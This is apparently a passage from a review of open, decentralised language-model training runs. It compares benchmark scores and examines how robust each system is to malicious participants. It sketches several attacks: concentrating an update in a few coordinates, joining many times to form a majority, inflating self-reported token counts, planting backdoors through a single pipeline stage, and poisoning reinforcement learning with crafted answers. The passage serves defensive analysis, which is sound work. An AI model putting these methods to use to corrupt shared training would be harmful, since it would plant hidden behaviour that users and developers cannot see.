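Lidin and colleagues also simulated three clients. One followed the standard procedure, one trained on twice as much data, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The rating correctly ranked the client with more data above the standard one and the outdated client below it. None of the three deliberately attacked the model. They write that normalising lengths "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", but give no measurements of this.

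### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is 60 times larger than Templar-1B. Its clients processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so the run was open in principle but required expensive hardware.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of local training and, on average, 70 seconds of communication and other overhead, so the processors were training about 94.5% of the time. At the reported averages, the main phase took roughly 5,500 rounds.

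At least 70 different participants contributed to the model over the whole run. In each round, an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates and 16.9 contributed, with a limit of 20 contributors. Gauntlet left out about 31% of submissions, for reasons that include failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying. Lidin and colleagues don't break these exclusions down by reason, so we can't tell from this figure how many attackers Gauntlet stopped, or whether there were any.

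The next table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet by approved participants, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, and with two models trained in data centres. Scores are percentages, and none of the models saw worked examples in the prompt.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
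| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is close to the two data-centre models, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, although LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is now a weak baseline. The exact ranking is also uncertain, because Sarfi and colleagues report an MMLU score of 61.1 for Covenant-72B, which would put it below both. They may have tested an earlier checkpoint or used different settings.

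These results show that a large, competent model can be trained with heavy compression and a changing set of participants. They are much weaker evidence that the training resists attack, because Lidin and colleagues report no controlled test in which some clients tried to damage Covenant-72B or plant a backdoor.

Another weakness of limiting the length of updates is that a client can still concentrate its update in a few coordinates. A SparseLoCo message for this model contains about 1.1 billion values. If a client set nearly all of them close to zero and put its whole length into 10,000 coordinates, each of these would be about 335 times as large as a typical honest value. Averaging over 17 clients would still leave each one about 20 times as large as a typical honest value. The loss test might catch this if it harmed ordinary predictions.

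An attacker with enough money could also join many times. Nine of 17 contributors would be a majority, and they would need 72 B200 processors at the recommended minimum of eight each. The attacker's clients would still have to score well enough to be selected, so competition from honest participants provides some protection. That competition depends on the rewards and the network that pays them. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor in 2026, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*.

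### Approved participants

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche avoid part of the problem by letting in only approved participants. This makes it harder for one attacker to join many times and allows organisers to hold participants responsible. It doesn't protect against faulty machines or approved participants whose computers have been hacked.

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8-bit quantisation and up to 14 nodes with eight H100 processors each. Clients took 100 steps between exchanges, and synchronising took about 8.3 minutes per round on average, compared with 70 seconds for the much larger Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1's 8-bit updates would be good input for a robust rule because they have a value for every coordinate and very little compression noise. But the participants combined them with an all-reduce, which passes partial sums between machines, whereas a robust rule would need the separate updates.

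Psyche Consilience used DeMo, so its messages were sparse. Its scores were much lower, but its use of approved participants may not be the reason, because the runs also differed in data, model and optimiser. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from Psyche's first run while the project was still under way.

### Failures and malice

A system can cope well with broken machines and still be easy to attack. Decoupled DiLoCo, introduced by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), illustrates the difference. It divides the processors into independent groups called learners, which send parts of their models to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners, one in most tests, and then allows a short grace period for others. If some learners fail, the rest carry on.

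In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of the available time on useful work. Conventional training that could adjust to failures spent 58%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens under the simulated failures scored an average of 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for conventional training.

The synchroniser weights each learner by

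tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken),

and the learners themselves report these numbers. If one of eight equal learners claimed ten times as many tokens as it had processed, its weight would rise a hundredfold and it would have about 93% of the total. The synchroniser averages the lengths and directions of updates separately, so one enormous update can't determine the direction through its size alone, but it can still inflate the average length. This is a reasonable design for a company that controls every machine. An open network would need another way to verify the reports and limit each learner's influence.

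### Later open runs

Open training has continued with different designs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing nodes were consumer graphics processors, and there were 669 joins and 607 departures during the run. Per unit of computing power, the run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre.

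Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each worker holds only one, so people with modest hardware can take part. Workers pass compressed intermediate results from stage to stage, and those in the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters. A Gauntlet-style validator would need the complete model to compute the loss, but Agora is designed so that no participant ever has it.

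Agora verifies participants' software package when they join, to keep out malicious ones. This check resembles the software attestation that Cheu and colleagues recommended for privacy systems, but it doesn't by itself guarantee what the machine does later. Avraham and colleagues also found that training of a smaller model got worse when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in averaging, and recovered once the system removed the failing workers. This experiment, like the tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, concerns failures rather than attacks.

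*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) removes the common model. Each client sends selected parameters to a few randomly chosen peers, which change every round. For each coordinate, a client averages its own value with those from the peers that sent one. This saves bandwidth but brings back the problem of having few senders per coordinate. Gauntlet would be hard to add because clients no longer have the same model. Lidin and colleagues let models drift apart in an early version of their system and found that this made scores difficult to compare.

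### Attacks on other parts of the system

When each participant holds only part of the model, an attacker can plant a backdoor without sending an update to the whole model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker that controls one intermediate stage of a language model during fine-tuning. The attacker sees neither the training text nor the model's answers. It first trains a backdoored copy of the model on its own, then uses that copy to introduce the backdoor gradually during the shared training.

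In that scenario, a single node holds each stage. Agora has several workers per stage, so averaging might dilute the attack, but it wouldn't identify the attacker. *SENTINEL* (2026) addresses this kind of training with integrity checks for each stage.

Reinforcement learning, which often follows pre-training, can be done without sending updates. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies a version in which participants generate several answers to each prompt, share the text and update their own models. Everyone can read what the others send, so compression hides nothing, but attackers can still teach the models bad behaviour through carefully written answers.

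The paper tests two defences. One checks how probable an answer is under the model that supposedly wrote it, and the other asks a language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped up to 100% of most attacks. The exception was an attack that slows everyone down with very long answers, which are practically impossible to distinguish from honest long answers unless the task has a length limit.
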